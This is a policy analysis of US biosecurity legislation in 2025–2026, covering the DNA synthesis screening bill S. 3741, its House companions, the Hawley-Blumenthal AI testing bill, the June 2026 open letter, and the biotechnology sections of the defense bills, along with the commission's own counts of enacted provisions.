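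Commerce would check compliance through audits and red-teaming at random intervals, which could mean placing fake orders for dangerous material to see whether a supplier fills them. A supplier that fails would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certified status. Recipients of federal funds could buy only from compliant suppliers, so a company without certified status would lose many university customers.

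The attorney general could also sue a supplier that breaks the rules on checking orders or customers. A court could order the supplier to stop and impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual or $750,000 on a company, adjusted yearly for inflation. These damages would not apply to a university that bought from a noncompliant supplier, because the bill ties them only to suppliers' duties.

Several provisions are meant to limit the burden. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip customer checks for products that are clearly harmless. The government would help suppliers interpret ambiguous results. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years, a much shorter interval than the 13-year wait for new guidance that the Biotechnology Commission criticized.

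The bill authorizes no new money, although NIST would have to test screening methods and do a good deal of research. It also has two faulty cross-references in its grace-period provisions. A committee could easily fix them, but they suggest the text still needed work when the senators introduced it.

The bill never mentions AI by name, but it notes that people are becoming better at designing new genetic sequences and would have NIST develop models that predict what a sequence does. Such models could help suppliers catch an AI-designed sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Not naming AI may make the bill easier to support, since a senator can vote for it without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. Neither sponsor mentioned AI in the announcement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Cotton referred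 to bad actors and outdated federal policies, and Klobuchar to bioweapons.

### The testing sandbox and the review of federal oversight

The rest of S. 3741 covers how the government oversees biological risk in general. NIST would have a year to set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox", a controlled setting where agencies, companies and outside experts could test biosecurity tools and ways of regulating them. For instance, NIST could compare two methods of checking customers before Commerce required either one.

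The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosecurity and biosafety and write a plan to improve it. The assessment would cover which agencies hold which powers, whether they use them well, and where the powers overlap or leave gaps. The office would have to start carrying out the plan within another 90 days, using the powers it already has, and tell Congress whether new ones are necessary.

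Evans, Lim and Jeffery, who work at the Federation of American Scientists, welcomed the review in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (2026) but called 90 days ambitious for work that involves so many agencies. They thought the government had spent decades adding rules after each incident and had seldom checked whether the rules worked. They wrote that some of those rules would not have prevented the incidents that led to them.

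The deadlines are also poorly coordinated. The bill directs the White House to consider ideas from the sandbox while carrying out its plan. The White House would have to begin that work within about 180 days of enactment, but NIST would have 365 days just to set up the sandbox. The first lessons would come after the main decisions, unless the White House revised the plan later.

The review could still address AI. Its instructions cover gaps that hinder the government in assessing "emerging risks", and officials could reasonably count the lack of required tests for biological AI models as such a gap. They could also leave it out, because nothing in the text directs them to look at AI.

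### How much of recommendation 4.4a is in the bill

Evans and colleagues traced the bill partly to the Biotechnology Commission's recommendation 4.4a, which called for reforming oversight. The bill covers only some of what the commission wanted.

| Part of 4.4a or the reasoning behind it | What S. 3741 contains |
|---|---|
| New entity at the Commerce Department | No new entity; Commerce and NIST take on the duties, and the White House review considers whether to create one |
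| Safety evaluations | Tests of screening systems and biosecurity tools, but not of AI models |
| Money for biosafety by design | No grants; the review identifies gaps in research funding |
| Standard best practices | NIST standards for screening, plus research to support wider biosafety standards |
| Clearer and quicker oversight | A 90-day review, and new screening rules at least every two years |

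The sponsors kept the Commerce Department's leading role but left out the most expensive parts, a new office and a grant program. S. 3741 would also make screening mandatory and attach penalties, whereas the commission's Recommendation 4.4a left open whether screening should be mandatory.

According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the commission endorsed the bill anyway. The endorsement is better evidence of the commission's position on mandatory screening than the wording of 4.4a. It is weaker evidence of the individual commissioners' positions, however. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, shows that by April 30, 2026, S. 3741 had one Democratic cosponsor, Klobuchar, and no Republican ones. Neither Young nor Padilla, the two senators on the commission, had joined in the bill's first three months.

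### The companion bills

H.R. 10197 appears to be the closest House match to S. 3741. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) says the bill aims to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". Members introduced it on August 31, 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published on November 12, two biosecurity specialists called both bills bipartisan and asked their sponsors to combine them.

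The specialists wanted the combined bill to cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, which would fix gaps in S. 3741. They also wanted it to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences, a specific check where S. 3741 has only general language on testing. They hoped it would become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

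The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 3029, has advanced further in Congress because it requires less. Its sponsors are Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican. The bill directs NIST to improve the accuracy of screening, help protect databases of dangerous sequences and develop ways to check that a supplier's system works. NIST would also bring together companies, universities, nonprofit groups and customers to agree on best practices. The bill sets aside $5 million a year for this work from 2027 through 2031, or $25 million in total, within NIST's existing authorization. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

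Unlike S. 3741, this bill mentions AI. It would have NIST write guidelines for managing risks in engineering biology, "including risks associated with the use of artificial intelligence". That phrase could cover a standard for testing biological design tools, but developers would not have to follow the standard.

The House passed H.R. 3029 on July 20, 2026, under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), the Congressional Record's account of the debate, includes only two speakers, Salinas and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, both in favor. It shows no roll call, so we can't tell how other members would have voted, only that nobody in either party objected strongly enough to insist on a recorded vote.

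Babin told the House that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". He repeated the point afterward in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, which described the standards as voluntary and said the bill imposed no new federal mandates. He probably expected some colleagues to oppose mandates. The vote is therefore evidence that the parties agree on better screening, but not that they agree on requiring it.

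A similar bill passed the House Science Committee in September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2024), so the idea predates the commission's action plan. The current version reached the Senate on July 21, 2026 (BillTrack50, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*).

According to NSCEB's August newsletter (NSCEB, 2026), the Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770) would give researchers one place to find high-quality biological data, especially data that the federal government manages or funds. Researchers could use the data to train AI models and design new biological functions. The bill corresponds to NSCEB's recommendation 4.1a. It is included here mainly as a contrast, because it would speed up research that makes biological design tools more capable. The commission's summary mentions competition with China but no controls on data that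 could help someone design a pathogen.

| Bill | Matching recommendation | Named sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, mandatory screening and review of oversight | 4.4a, in part | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat (April 2026) | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197, security of DNA synthesis | Probably 4.4a, in part | Both parties | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, August 2026 |
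| H.R. 3029, voluntary screening standards | 4.4a, best practices only | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Passed the House, July 2026; sent to the Senate |
| H.R. 9307, Web of Biological Data | 4.1a | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Introduced June 2026 |
| S. 4770, Web of Biological Data | 4.1a | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats | Introduced June 2026 |

Young and Padilla are two of the four senators behind the data bill, but in April neither was a cosponsor of S. 3741. This fits the priorities of the action plan, which gave more space to data and industry than to preventing harm. But senators may have many reasons not to cosponsor a bill, and Young had been preparing his own package on AI and biotechnology.

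### Bills on testing AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which did not come from the commissions' work, is the bill closest to a testing requirement. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing those systems. The program would consider dangers from advanced AI in general, which could include help with biological weapons.

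Pannu wanted CAISI to cover specialized design tools, while Hawley and Blumenthal aimed their bill at the largest general-purpose systems. It would probably not cover a design tool that a university trained at modest cost. But their program would also check for systems that escape human control, a possibility that none of the DNA bills addresses directly.

Supporters of more testing have also sought funding without a requirement that companies take part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative urged Congress to fund CAISI every year and to spend 1 to 2 percent of federal biotechnology investment on biosafety and biosecurity. That would be $150 million to $300 million of the $15 billion the Biotechnology Commission requested. Regular funding would let CAISI hire biologists and build better tests.

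The bills that reflect the commission's recommendations are about other things. In its August newsletter, NSCEB reported that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had endorsed five of them. Two are about data, one is about a "living library", and one is about increasing biological production. The fifth, S. 3741, is the only one that would create duties to prevent misuse. DeepMind is one of the leading developers of both chatbots and biological design tools, but the bill would place those duties on DNA suppliers.

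### Senator Paul's plan for a review board

Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who helped keep the Biosecure Act out of the defense bill in 2024, has proposed the Risky Research Review Act. It would create an independent board to decide whether federal agencies may fund high-risk research in the life sciences. An agency would need the board's permission, for example, to fund an experiment that might make a virus spread more easily.

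Paul's plan would have a board review experiments before the government funded them, while S. 3741 would have DNA suppliers screen orders regardless of who was paying. A board that reviews only federal grants would miss a good deal of research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Screening would do little about a risky experiment at a respected laboratory, because a supplier would normally approve the order.

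The two plans could therefore work together, but their supporters disagree about whom to trust with oversight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also wanted a biosecurity review before agencies award grants, but it would have left the review to the agencies. Paul's supporters think an agency that pays for research has a reason to underestimate its dangers. Scientists who oppose the board may worry that it would delay vaccine research or reject projects for political reasons. Under S. 3741, the White House would advise Congress on whether to put oversight under one government body, and Congress would decide later.

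### What the distance between the sponsors can show

Cotton and Klobuchar are useful for showing how to apply the ideological scores from Voteview. Suppose a conservative Republican like Cotton is at +0.6 and a mainstream Democrat like Klobuchar is at −0.3. These are round numbers for illustration, not the senators' published scores. The distance between them is

0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9

or almost half the length of the scale.

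The model behind the scores also predicts how other members would vote. On a single dimension, each roll call has a cutting point halfway between the outcome if the measure passes and the outcome if it fails. The model predicts that, apart from random error, everyone on one side of this point will vote yes and everyone on the other side will vote no. If two sponsors at −0.3 and +0.6 would both vote yes, the cutting point cannot lie between them. It might be at −0.5, with only members to its left voting no, or at +0.8, with only members to its right voting no. Either way, the model predicts yes votes from everyone between the two sponsors and from one end of the scale.

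That would be a very large majority, but the two senators' sponsorship can't establish that it exists. The calculation assumes that the vote would follow the usual left-right line, and votes on biotechnology may not. Paul and Raskin opposed the Biosecure Act from opposite ends of that scale, which a single cutting point can't explain. Sponsors are also not a random sample of the Senate, since two senators who care about bioweapons can sponsor a bill together even if most of their colleagues are indifferent.

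The distance between the first two sponsors' scores makes it less likely that they worked together only out of habit, but a growing number of cosponsors from both parties would be better evidence of broader support in the Senate.

### The open letter of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies joined DNA suppliers, scientists and former officials in asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank, helped organize the letter, published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The Biotechnology Commission promoted the letter in its June newsletter and counted 69 signatories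 (NSCEB, 2026). Others have signed since.

The signatories described the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed", which fits the results of the laboratory trial, and did not claim that AI already lets amateurs make weapons. They argued that AI systems are improving quickly and that the lack of knowledge that has held attackers back may not last. They added that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

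The signatories differ in their views and their work. Amodei has often warned about the dangers of AI, while Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, is known for arguing that people should think of it as a normal technology. Nathan Lambert and Aviya Skowron, who work on open AI models, signed alongside the heads of companies that keep their best models closed. Other signatories include Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virus research, and David Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize for designing proteins.

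Support from policy organizations leans toward the center and the right. The letter's signatories include people from American Compass, a conservative group, and the Mercatus Center, which favors free markets. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026), Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute called screening one of the rare issues with real momentum in both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman, endorsed S. 3741 (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) also welcomed the bill. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig is one of the better-known liberals on the letter, but nobody signed it for a large progressive think tank such as the Center for American Progress. That absence isn't evidence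 of opposition, but it makes the letter stronger evidence of agreement among technologists, security experts and conservatives than of agreement between the organized left and right.

The letter's signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records of their orders and the sequences they make, which S. 3741 does not require, so that investigators could trace a dangerous agent to its source. This would partly make up for the weakness in the bill's protection against split orders, because investigators could search the records for pieces that had looked harmless when each supplier shipped them. However, suppliers would have to store sensitive information about their customers' research and protect it from theft.

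The request was fairly easy for AI companies to make because most of the cost would fall on others. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, pointed out that the companies' own technology had contributed to the danger they wanted Congress to reduce. The letter proposes no tests, reports or restrictions for AI models. The AI executives' signatures are good evidence that they would not oppose a screening law, but very little evidence of whether they would accept a law on model evaluation. Executives at the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM also signed, and their signatures are more persuasive because their companies would have to obey the rules.

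### Arguments against mandatory screening

Jason Gammack, who runs Ansa Biotechnologies, acknowledged in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI-designed sequences could make a screening list less useful. This could weaken S. 3741, which bases its screening requirement on a list. Unless Commerce defines some entries by what a sequence does, a supplier could ship an unlisted design without breaking the rule.

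Gammack's answer was to require screening while improving the technology. The bill takes some steps toward this through research on predicting function, quick additions to the list and regular tests of suppliers. Customer checks also help, since they can expose a suspicious buyer even if the software finds nothing wrong with the order. And many attackers would lack the skill to redesign a pathogen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a summary of the bill, says about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses. That figure is hard to verify, but if it is even roughly right, screening for known viruses would be worthwhile whatever AI can do.

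As with cloud labs, customer checks would do little against an AI system working through an approved account. S. 3741 would also let suppliers review some approved customers faster. A supplier could still stop a sequence on the list, but to catch anything else, the laboratory would probably have to require a person to approve each order an AI system places.

Small suppliers have reason to worry about cost. Gammack acknowledged that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away business. If every supplier needed at least two specialists to review flagged orders, at a total cost of $300,000 a year, that would be 6 percent of revenue for a firm with $5 million in sales but 0.3 percent for a firm with $100 million. The maximum penalty is also the same for both firms. Exempting small suppliers would be risky because an attacker could order from one of them. The government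 could instead pay for shared screening software or expert advice, and the bill's technical assistance program is a modest start.

Responsible suppliers already pay for screening, and a mandate would make their US competitors pay for it too. Whether a small company gains or loses would therefore depend largely on whether it already screens.

Foreign suppliers are harder to control. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. They add that many suppliers work in countries whose governments have not yet considered the issue, and that the absence of rules often doesn't reflect opposition. S. 3741 would cover a foreign company that sells to US buyers, but the attorney general might struggle to collect damages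 from one with no US office or assets. The bill also doesn't direct customs officers to stop such a company's packages.

Access to American customers may be a better incentive for foreign companies to screen DNA orders than the threat of a lawsuit. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could widen screening globally because foreign companies want to sell in the American market. This incentive would work best for large exporters. It would not affect suppliers that serve only their own region, so an attacker outside the United States would still have places to buy unscreened DNA.

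Mehta and Hopkins also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. The sponsors' list of endorsements gives some grounds for concern because it includes three large suppliers (Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks) and Aclid, which sells screening software. All four could gain if the law raised competitors' costs or created demand for their products. Ginkgo's chief executive was also the Biotechnology Commission's first chair.

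The companies may be right despite their self-interest, since a sensible law would also appeal to firms that already screen. The greater risk is in the details Commerce would settle later, such as whether to approve only certain software. S. 3741 provides some protection through a public process for suggesting sequences and a duty to consult academics as well as companies. Commerce could add more by judging suppliers on how many test orders they catch, whichever product they use.

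California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements in that state, and Gammack feared that differing state laws would be difficult to administer. The open letter's signatories also wanted a consistent national standard, but they encouraged states to consider action based on existing federal and industry guidelines. S. 3741 would replace earlier voluntary federal guidelines, but it has no clause overriding state laws. Companies that want a single set of rules would probably ask for such a clause, and some Democrats might object if it stopped states from setting stricter standards.

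### Why screening has had an easier path than model testing

The number of bills, the range of outside supporters and the House vote on H.R. 3029 show more support for DNA screening than for AI testing. Sponsor counts alone don't show this difference, because S. 3741 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on AI testing each began with one senator from each party.

Longer experience with DNA screening is probably the main reason. Scientists showed the danger in 2002 by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, several years before the first federal guidance. Lawmakers who want to require screening can point to companies that have done it for years, while those who want to require biological tests of AI models have to explain why Congress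 should mandate tests that specialists are still trying to improve.

A DNA screening mandate and an AI testing law would also affect businesses differently. Many of the largest DNA suppliers want a screening mandate because they already screen, and AI companies can support one with little effect on their own business. A testing law could delay AI companies' products, so members of Congress who see AI as a race with China have a reason to oppose it.

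Some lawmakers still came to DNA screening through concern about AI. McCormick joined an earlier bipartisan letter on screening, which Congresswoman Julia Brownley's office released as *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*. He said at the time that Congress must prevent malicious people from using AI to endanger daily life. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, gave a similar warning about misuse. McCormick later cosponsored H.R. 3029. For members like him, screening is a way to respond to the danger without regulating AI companies.

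Despite this, Congress has not passed a mandate. Mehta and Hopkins listed gridlock and limits on each body's authority among the obstacles. The bills are spread across committees for science, commerce and health, and each committee can slow a combined version. In September 2026, members of the House biotechnology caucus named AI-enabled gene synthesis as a priority but told Legis1 they would not push new legislation before the end of the year.

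## What Congress enacted from the 2025 action plan and what it left aside

Congress wrote parts of the 2025 action plan into law within nine months, mostly through the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The sections that can be confirmed concern military biotechnology and competition with China, and none deals directly with AI-enabled biological risk. The closest Congress has come is a section in the Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would stop the Pentagon from buying AI models that don't meet a biosecurity framework. Committee approval is that bill's last confirmed step.

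### The biotechnology sections of the fiscal 2026 act

The commission's plan came out in April 2025, while the armed services committees were preparing that year's defense bill. Both committees approved versions with biotechnology sections by July. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) described four in the Senate version:

- a biotechnology strategy for the whole Defense Department
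- guidelines for ethical and responsible use of biotechnology
- a Biotechnology Management Office, under a senior official with relevant experience
- authority for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, to coordinate biodefense with allies

The House committee's version had similar language on the strategy and the guidelines but no direct counterpart to the office. Breaking Defense judged that the two versions reflected many of the commission's recommendations. *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, also linked them to the recommendations. The committees were not a neutral audience, because their senior members had chosen eight of the 12 original commissioners.

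President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The table sorts the relevant sections listed in the Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

| Subject | Confirmed in the enacted text | Bearing on AI-enabled biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Section 246, on the Defense Department's biotechnology strategy | Indirect at most |
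| China | Section 851, limits on Chinese biotechnology suppliers; a separate title restricting US investment in certain foreign technology | Indirect at most |
| Data | None | None |
| Workforce | None | None |
| Biosecurity | None | None |
| AI | Sections 224 and 1534, on AI institutes and AI testing environments for the military | None stated; AAU's summary doesn't mention biology |

Section 246 requires the department to report to Congress on what emerging biotechnologies mean for national security and to propose improvements to its strategy. The department must also weigh the benefits of a "grand challenge", a research competition aimed at one hard problem. The report could cover AI-designed pathogens, but AAU's summary doesn't mention any requirement to do so.

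The act probably also created the management office, which only one chamber had originally proposed. In June 2026 the Senate committee told Pentagon analysts to work with the Biotechnology Management Office on a comparison with China, which implies that the office already existed.

The table is incomplete because AAU picked 22 sections that affect research universities. The commission counted 21 of its own provisions as enacted by January 1, 2026. Some of these may have come from the act's intelligence programs, since the Senate intelligence committee's bill had biotechnology provisions that Young and Padilla praised. One of the unlisted provisions could concern biological weapons. But recommendation 4.4a is the plan's only top priority on preventing harm, and S. 3741, the DNA screening bill that would carry out part of it, has not become law.

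### The limits on Chinese suppliers

Section 851 is an updated version of the Biosecure Act and corresponds to recommendation 2.5b. It bars federal agencies from buying or using equipment and services from "biotechnology companies of concern", as Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) explained. Contractors and grant recipients also may not use such equipment or services in federally supported work. For example, a university laboratory with a federal grant to study a virus could not use a listed company's gene sequencer for that project.

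Negotiators had dropped the BIOSECURE measure from the NDAA a year earlier, partly because of concerns about due process for the companies, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The 2024 bill named particular Chinese companies. The enacted version has the White House budget office publish a list of companies instead, according to JD Supra's *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*. The limits also apply to biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. An agency's decision to list a company is easier to contest and correct than a name in a statute, so the change answered part of the due process objection. It also let lawmakers vote for the limits without deciding on each company.

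Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how much the law would do. Morrison Foerster expected that companies could lose enough federal money to force them to comply, and Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025) predicted significant effects on supply chains. Days before the House vote, BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted little effect from either the China measures or the sections on commercializing military research. The law's effect depends largely on which companies the government lists and how many American firms rely on them for federal work. The Pentagon updated its own list in June 2026, and Young applauded the decision to identify biotechnology companies with Chinese military ties.

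These limits are a substantial achievement for the commission, which endorsed the Biosecure Act in May 2024, almost a year before its final report. But they have little to do with AI-enabled biological risk. They may reduce the amount of American genetic data that reaches Chinese companies, and some of that data could help train biological design tools. They do not require suppliers to check their orders or AI developers to test their models.

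### What a vote on the whole act can show

The House passed the final text by 312 to 112 on December 10, 2025, McGuireWoods Consulting reported. The Senate passed it a week later by 77 to 20, according to *CEO Innovation Policy Update* (2025), a newsletter from MassBio, the Massachusetts biotechnology industry group. Both majorities were large and bipartisan, but the votes were on the act as a whole and don't measure support for its biotechnology sections.

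The act authorized $890.6 billion, by AAU's figures. It also repealed longstanding sanctions on Syria and included a fentanyl bill, according to Baker McKenzie's *US President Signs Defense Policy Bill Significantly Expanding Authorities Over Sanctions*. Another section restricts painful military research on cats and dogs. The Senate Armed Services Committee's list of accepted amendments for fiscal 2027 includes one that would transfer national forest land in Wisconsin to a concrete company.

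A little arithmetic shows how weak the inference is. Let b be the value a member places on the biotechnology sections and r the value of everything else in the act, both compared with having no act at all. The member votes yes if

b + r > 0

A member who values the rest of the act enough will vote yes even if he or she would have preferred to remove the biotechnology sections. A member who opposes the rest strongly enough will vote no despite liking those sections. The vote therefore shows only that most members did not dislike the biotechnology sections enough to give up the rest of the act.

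A section's history is more informative. Opponents got the supplier limits removed in 2024, so negotiators were willing to leave them out. When the limits returned a year later with different wording, those with the power to stop them had either accepted them or lost the argument. The House had also passed a standalone version in September 2024, which NSCEB welcomed. That bill had no military pay raise that members could cite as their reason for supporting it. The evidence of support is therefore much stronger for the supplier limits than for section 246, which calls for a report and probably gave few members a reason to object.

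### The commission's own counts

On January 1, 2026, NSCEB counted 32 legislative provisions that reflected its recommendations, of which 21 had become law and 11 were pending. Later counts use different units, so progress is hard to track.

| Date in 2026 | Recommendations with legislative action | Standalone bills | Provisions signed into law |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Not given; 32 provisions | Not given | 21 |
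| April 1 | 34 | 14 | 25 |
| May 1 | 35 | 21 | 26 |
| June 1 | 35, later revised to 36 | 27, later revised to 29 | 26 |
| August 1 | 40 | 32 | 26 |

The January figure of 32 counts provisions, while the same figure in August counts standalone bills. The August figure of 40 counts recommendations, so comparing it with January's 32 provisions does not show how much action grew. The April figures in NSCEB's newsletter are a fairer starting point because they include 34 recommendations as well as 39 provisions.

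From April to August, members introduced 18 more bills and acted on six more recommendations, but only one more provision became law. That was probably the renewal of two federal research programs for small businesses (recommendation 2.2d), which had passed both chambers and was waiting for the president's signature at the start of April. The rise in bills shows that the commission was good at finding sponsors, but not that Congress became more willing to pass their bills.

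The 26 provisions do not mean that Congress enacted 53 percent of the plan's 49 recommendations, because one provision can reflect several recommendations and several provisions can reflect the same one. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* has examples of both. One amendment, the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, covers recommendations 1.1a, 1.2a, 2.1a and 6.2a. Two others would build different kinds of pilot factories, and both reflect 2.3a.

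In September NSCEB reported that the 26 enacted provisions reflect 25 recommendations, "either in full or in part". The commission also tracks items outside the plan's main list of 49, such as an "Additional Consideration" on a national security adviser in the Agriculture Department. If all 25 are on the main list, Congress has enacted at least part of 51 percent of the plan's recommendations. Young's statement in June that policymakers had "moved forward on more than half" of the recommendations is therefore defensible, whether he meant partial enactment or any legislative action.

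"In part" covers a wide range of provisions. Holding a research competition and assessing whether to hold one might both count as reflecting a recommendation to hold it, although the assessment takes only some Pentagon staff time and the competition could cost much more. A better measure would separate provisions that create a duty or restriction from those that order a study, and record whether Congress funded them.

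The commission counts 32 standalone bills, but its newsletters, its amendment list and sponsors' announcements identify only 17 differently titled bills introduced by August 1. Those have 23 bill numbers if House and Senate versions count separately, so the commission's total must include others. Of the 17, only S. 3741 would require companies to guard against the misuse of biology. The Biodefense Diplomacy Enhancement Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by the end of March, would have the State Department work with allies on biosecurity and export controls. Most of the others would support data, manufacturing or the workforce.

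The commission's September newsletter still used the August 1 figures. The commission also published newsletters in October and November, so the counts after August may be higher.

### The two versions of the fiscal 2027 defense bill

In June 2026 the House and Senate armed services committees approved defense bills for fiscal 2027, and only the Senate version had a listed section on the biological risks of AI. Section 1654 would require the defense secretary to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing biosecurity risks from AI models, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). The Defense Department would be unable to buy models inconsistent with the framework.

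This would give model evaluation more force than either commission has proposed. Only developers that wanted to sell to the military would have to meet the department's standard. Congress had already used federal purchasing in the same way against Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The method suits lawmakers who dislike regulation because the government sets conditions on its own purchases and leaves private sales alone.

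The section would bar only military purchases, so a company could still publicly release a model that failed the test. A university that gives away a biological design tool may have nothing to sell to the Pentagon, so the ban would give it no reason to comply. The defense secretary would also decide what the framework requires, and a weak framework would stop few purchases. However, the phrase "biosecurity risks posed by artificial intelligence models" is broad enough to cover an AI system that acts without a human attacker, a case neither commission has examined.

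Section 1654 was in the chairman's draft, so it needed no separate amendment. This is evidence that the Republican who led the committee wanted the section or was willing to accept it. It is weaker evidence of the other members' views, because they approved the bill as a whole. The commission listed the section among the bill's key biotechnology provisions but did not match it to a recommendation, and none of the action plan's top priorities calls for such a framework. The closest proposal in the commission's work is the model assessment group that staff suggested in 2024, which would have had no control over purchases.

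Another Senate provision, Section 882, would require the department to bar certain organizations it works with from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. This could keep dangerous knowledge from a hostile state, but it would not address domestic misuse.

The House committee concentrated on making and using biotechnology. NSCEB listed ten items in the committee's bill text, including prizes for research, a pilot program to manufacture biological products near troops, and a test of biologically made flame-resistant treatments for uniforms. Six of the ten entered through en bloc votes. One would test wastewater at certain military bases and try out a system that can detect pathogens without being set to look for a particular one. Such a system could help against an AI-designed virus that no existing test can detect. Another would fund cloud laboratories,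 at least one of them for biotechnology.

House members submitted at least 13 further amendments based on the commission's work. They cover 14 numbered recommendations and one additional consideration, but not recommendation 4.4a. A submitted amendment is little stronger evidence that Congress accepted a recommendation than an introduced bill is, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor.

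The commission expected both chambers to take up their bills in July. As of December 2026, the last confirmed step for either bill is committee approval in June, so neither section 1654 nor the House items can be counted as enacted. The commission's list of House items includes nothing like section 1654, so negotiators would have to decide whether to keep it.

### The coordination office and simpler regulation

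The plan's first recommendation, 1.1a, was to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. On April 9, 2025, the day after the plan came out, the commission's four lawmakers introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387 and H.R. 2756) to establish it. The office would lead federal work on biotechnology and streamline its regulation, according to the National Law Review's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act Would Implement Recommendations*.

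The Senate health committee did not hold a hearing that covered the bill until March 19, 2026, eleven months later. The bill tracker WTFVote showed no further action by June (*National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*, 2025). Bice, with two other Republicans and four Democrats, then offered the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill.

The bill is one of the first two that the House BIOTech Caucus endorsed. An endorsement requires the support of at least 75 percent of the caucus's voting members, according to *Co-Chairs Houlahan, Bice Announce First BIOTech Caucus Legislative Endorsements*, from Rep. Chrissy Houlahan's office. That is a high threshold for a bipartisan group. But the caucus had 62 members in June 2026, about one-seventh of the House, and all of them had joined because they were interested in biotechnology.

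One likely obstacle is dislike of new bureaucracy. A White House office would add staff and meetings, and agencies that regulate biotechnology might resent taking direction from it. Young answered that the bill would make existing agencies work together "with greater efficiency". That is plausible if the office can settle disputes between agencies, but if it can only ask them to cooperate, companies may end up dealing with one more office and the same rules.

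Simpler product regulation, recommendation 2.1a, depends partly on the same bill. According to the National Law Review, the commission argued in its January 2026 paper that the US system is "built on laws that predate biotechnology" and that China's lets developers move faster. Combining simpler regulation with a White House coordination office may broaden the bill's appeal, but it also gives people two reasons to object. A conservative who wants fewer rules may not want another White House office, and a consumer advocate who wants better coordination may fear weaker safety reviews. The available records do not show which objection held the bill back. Divided jurisdiction could also explain much of the delay, because biotechnology products fall under several agencies and therefore several committees.

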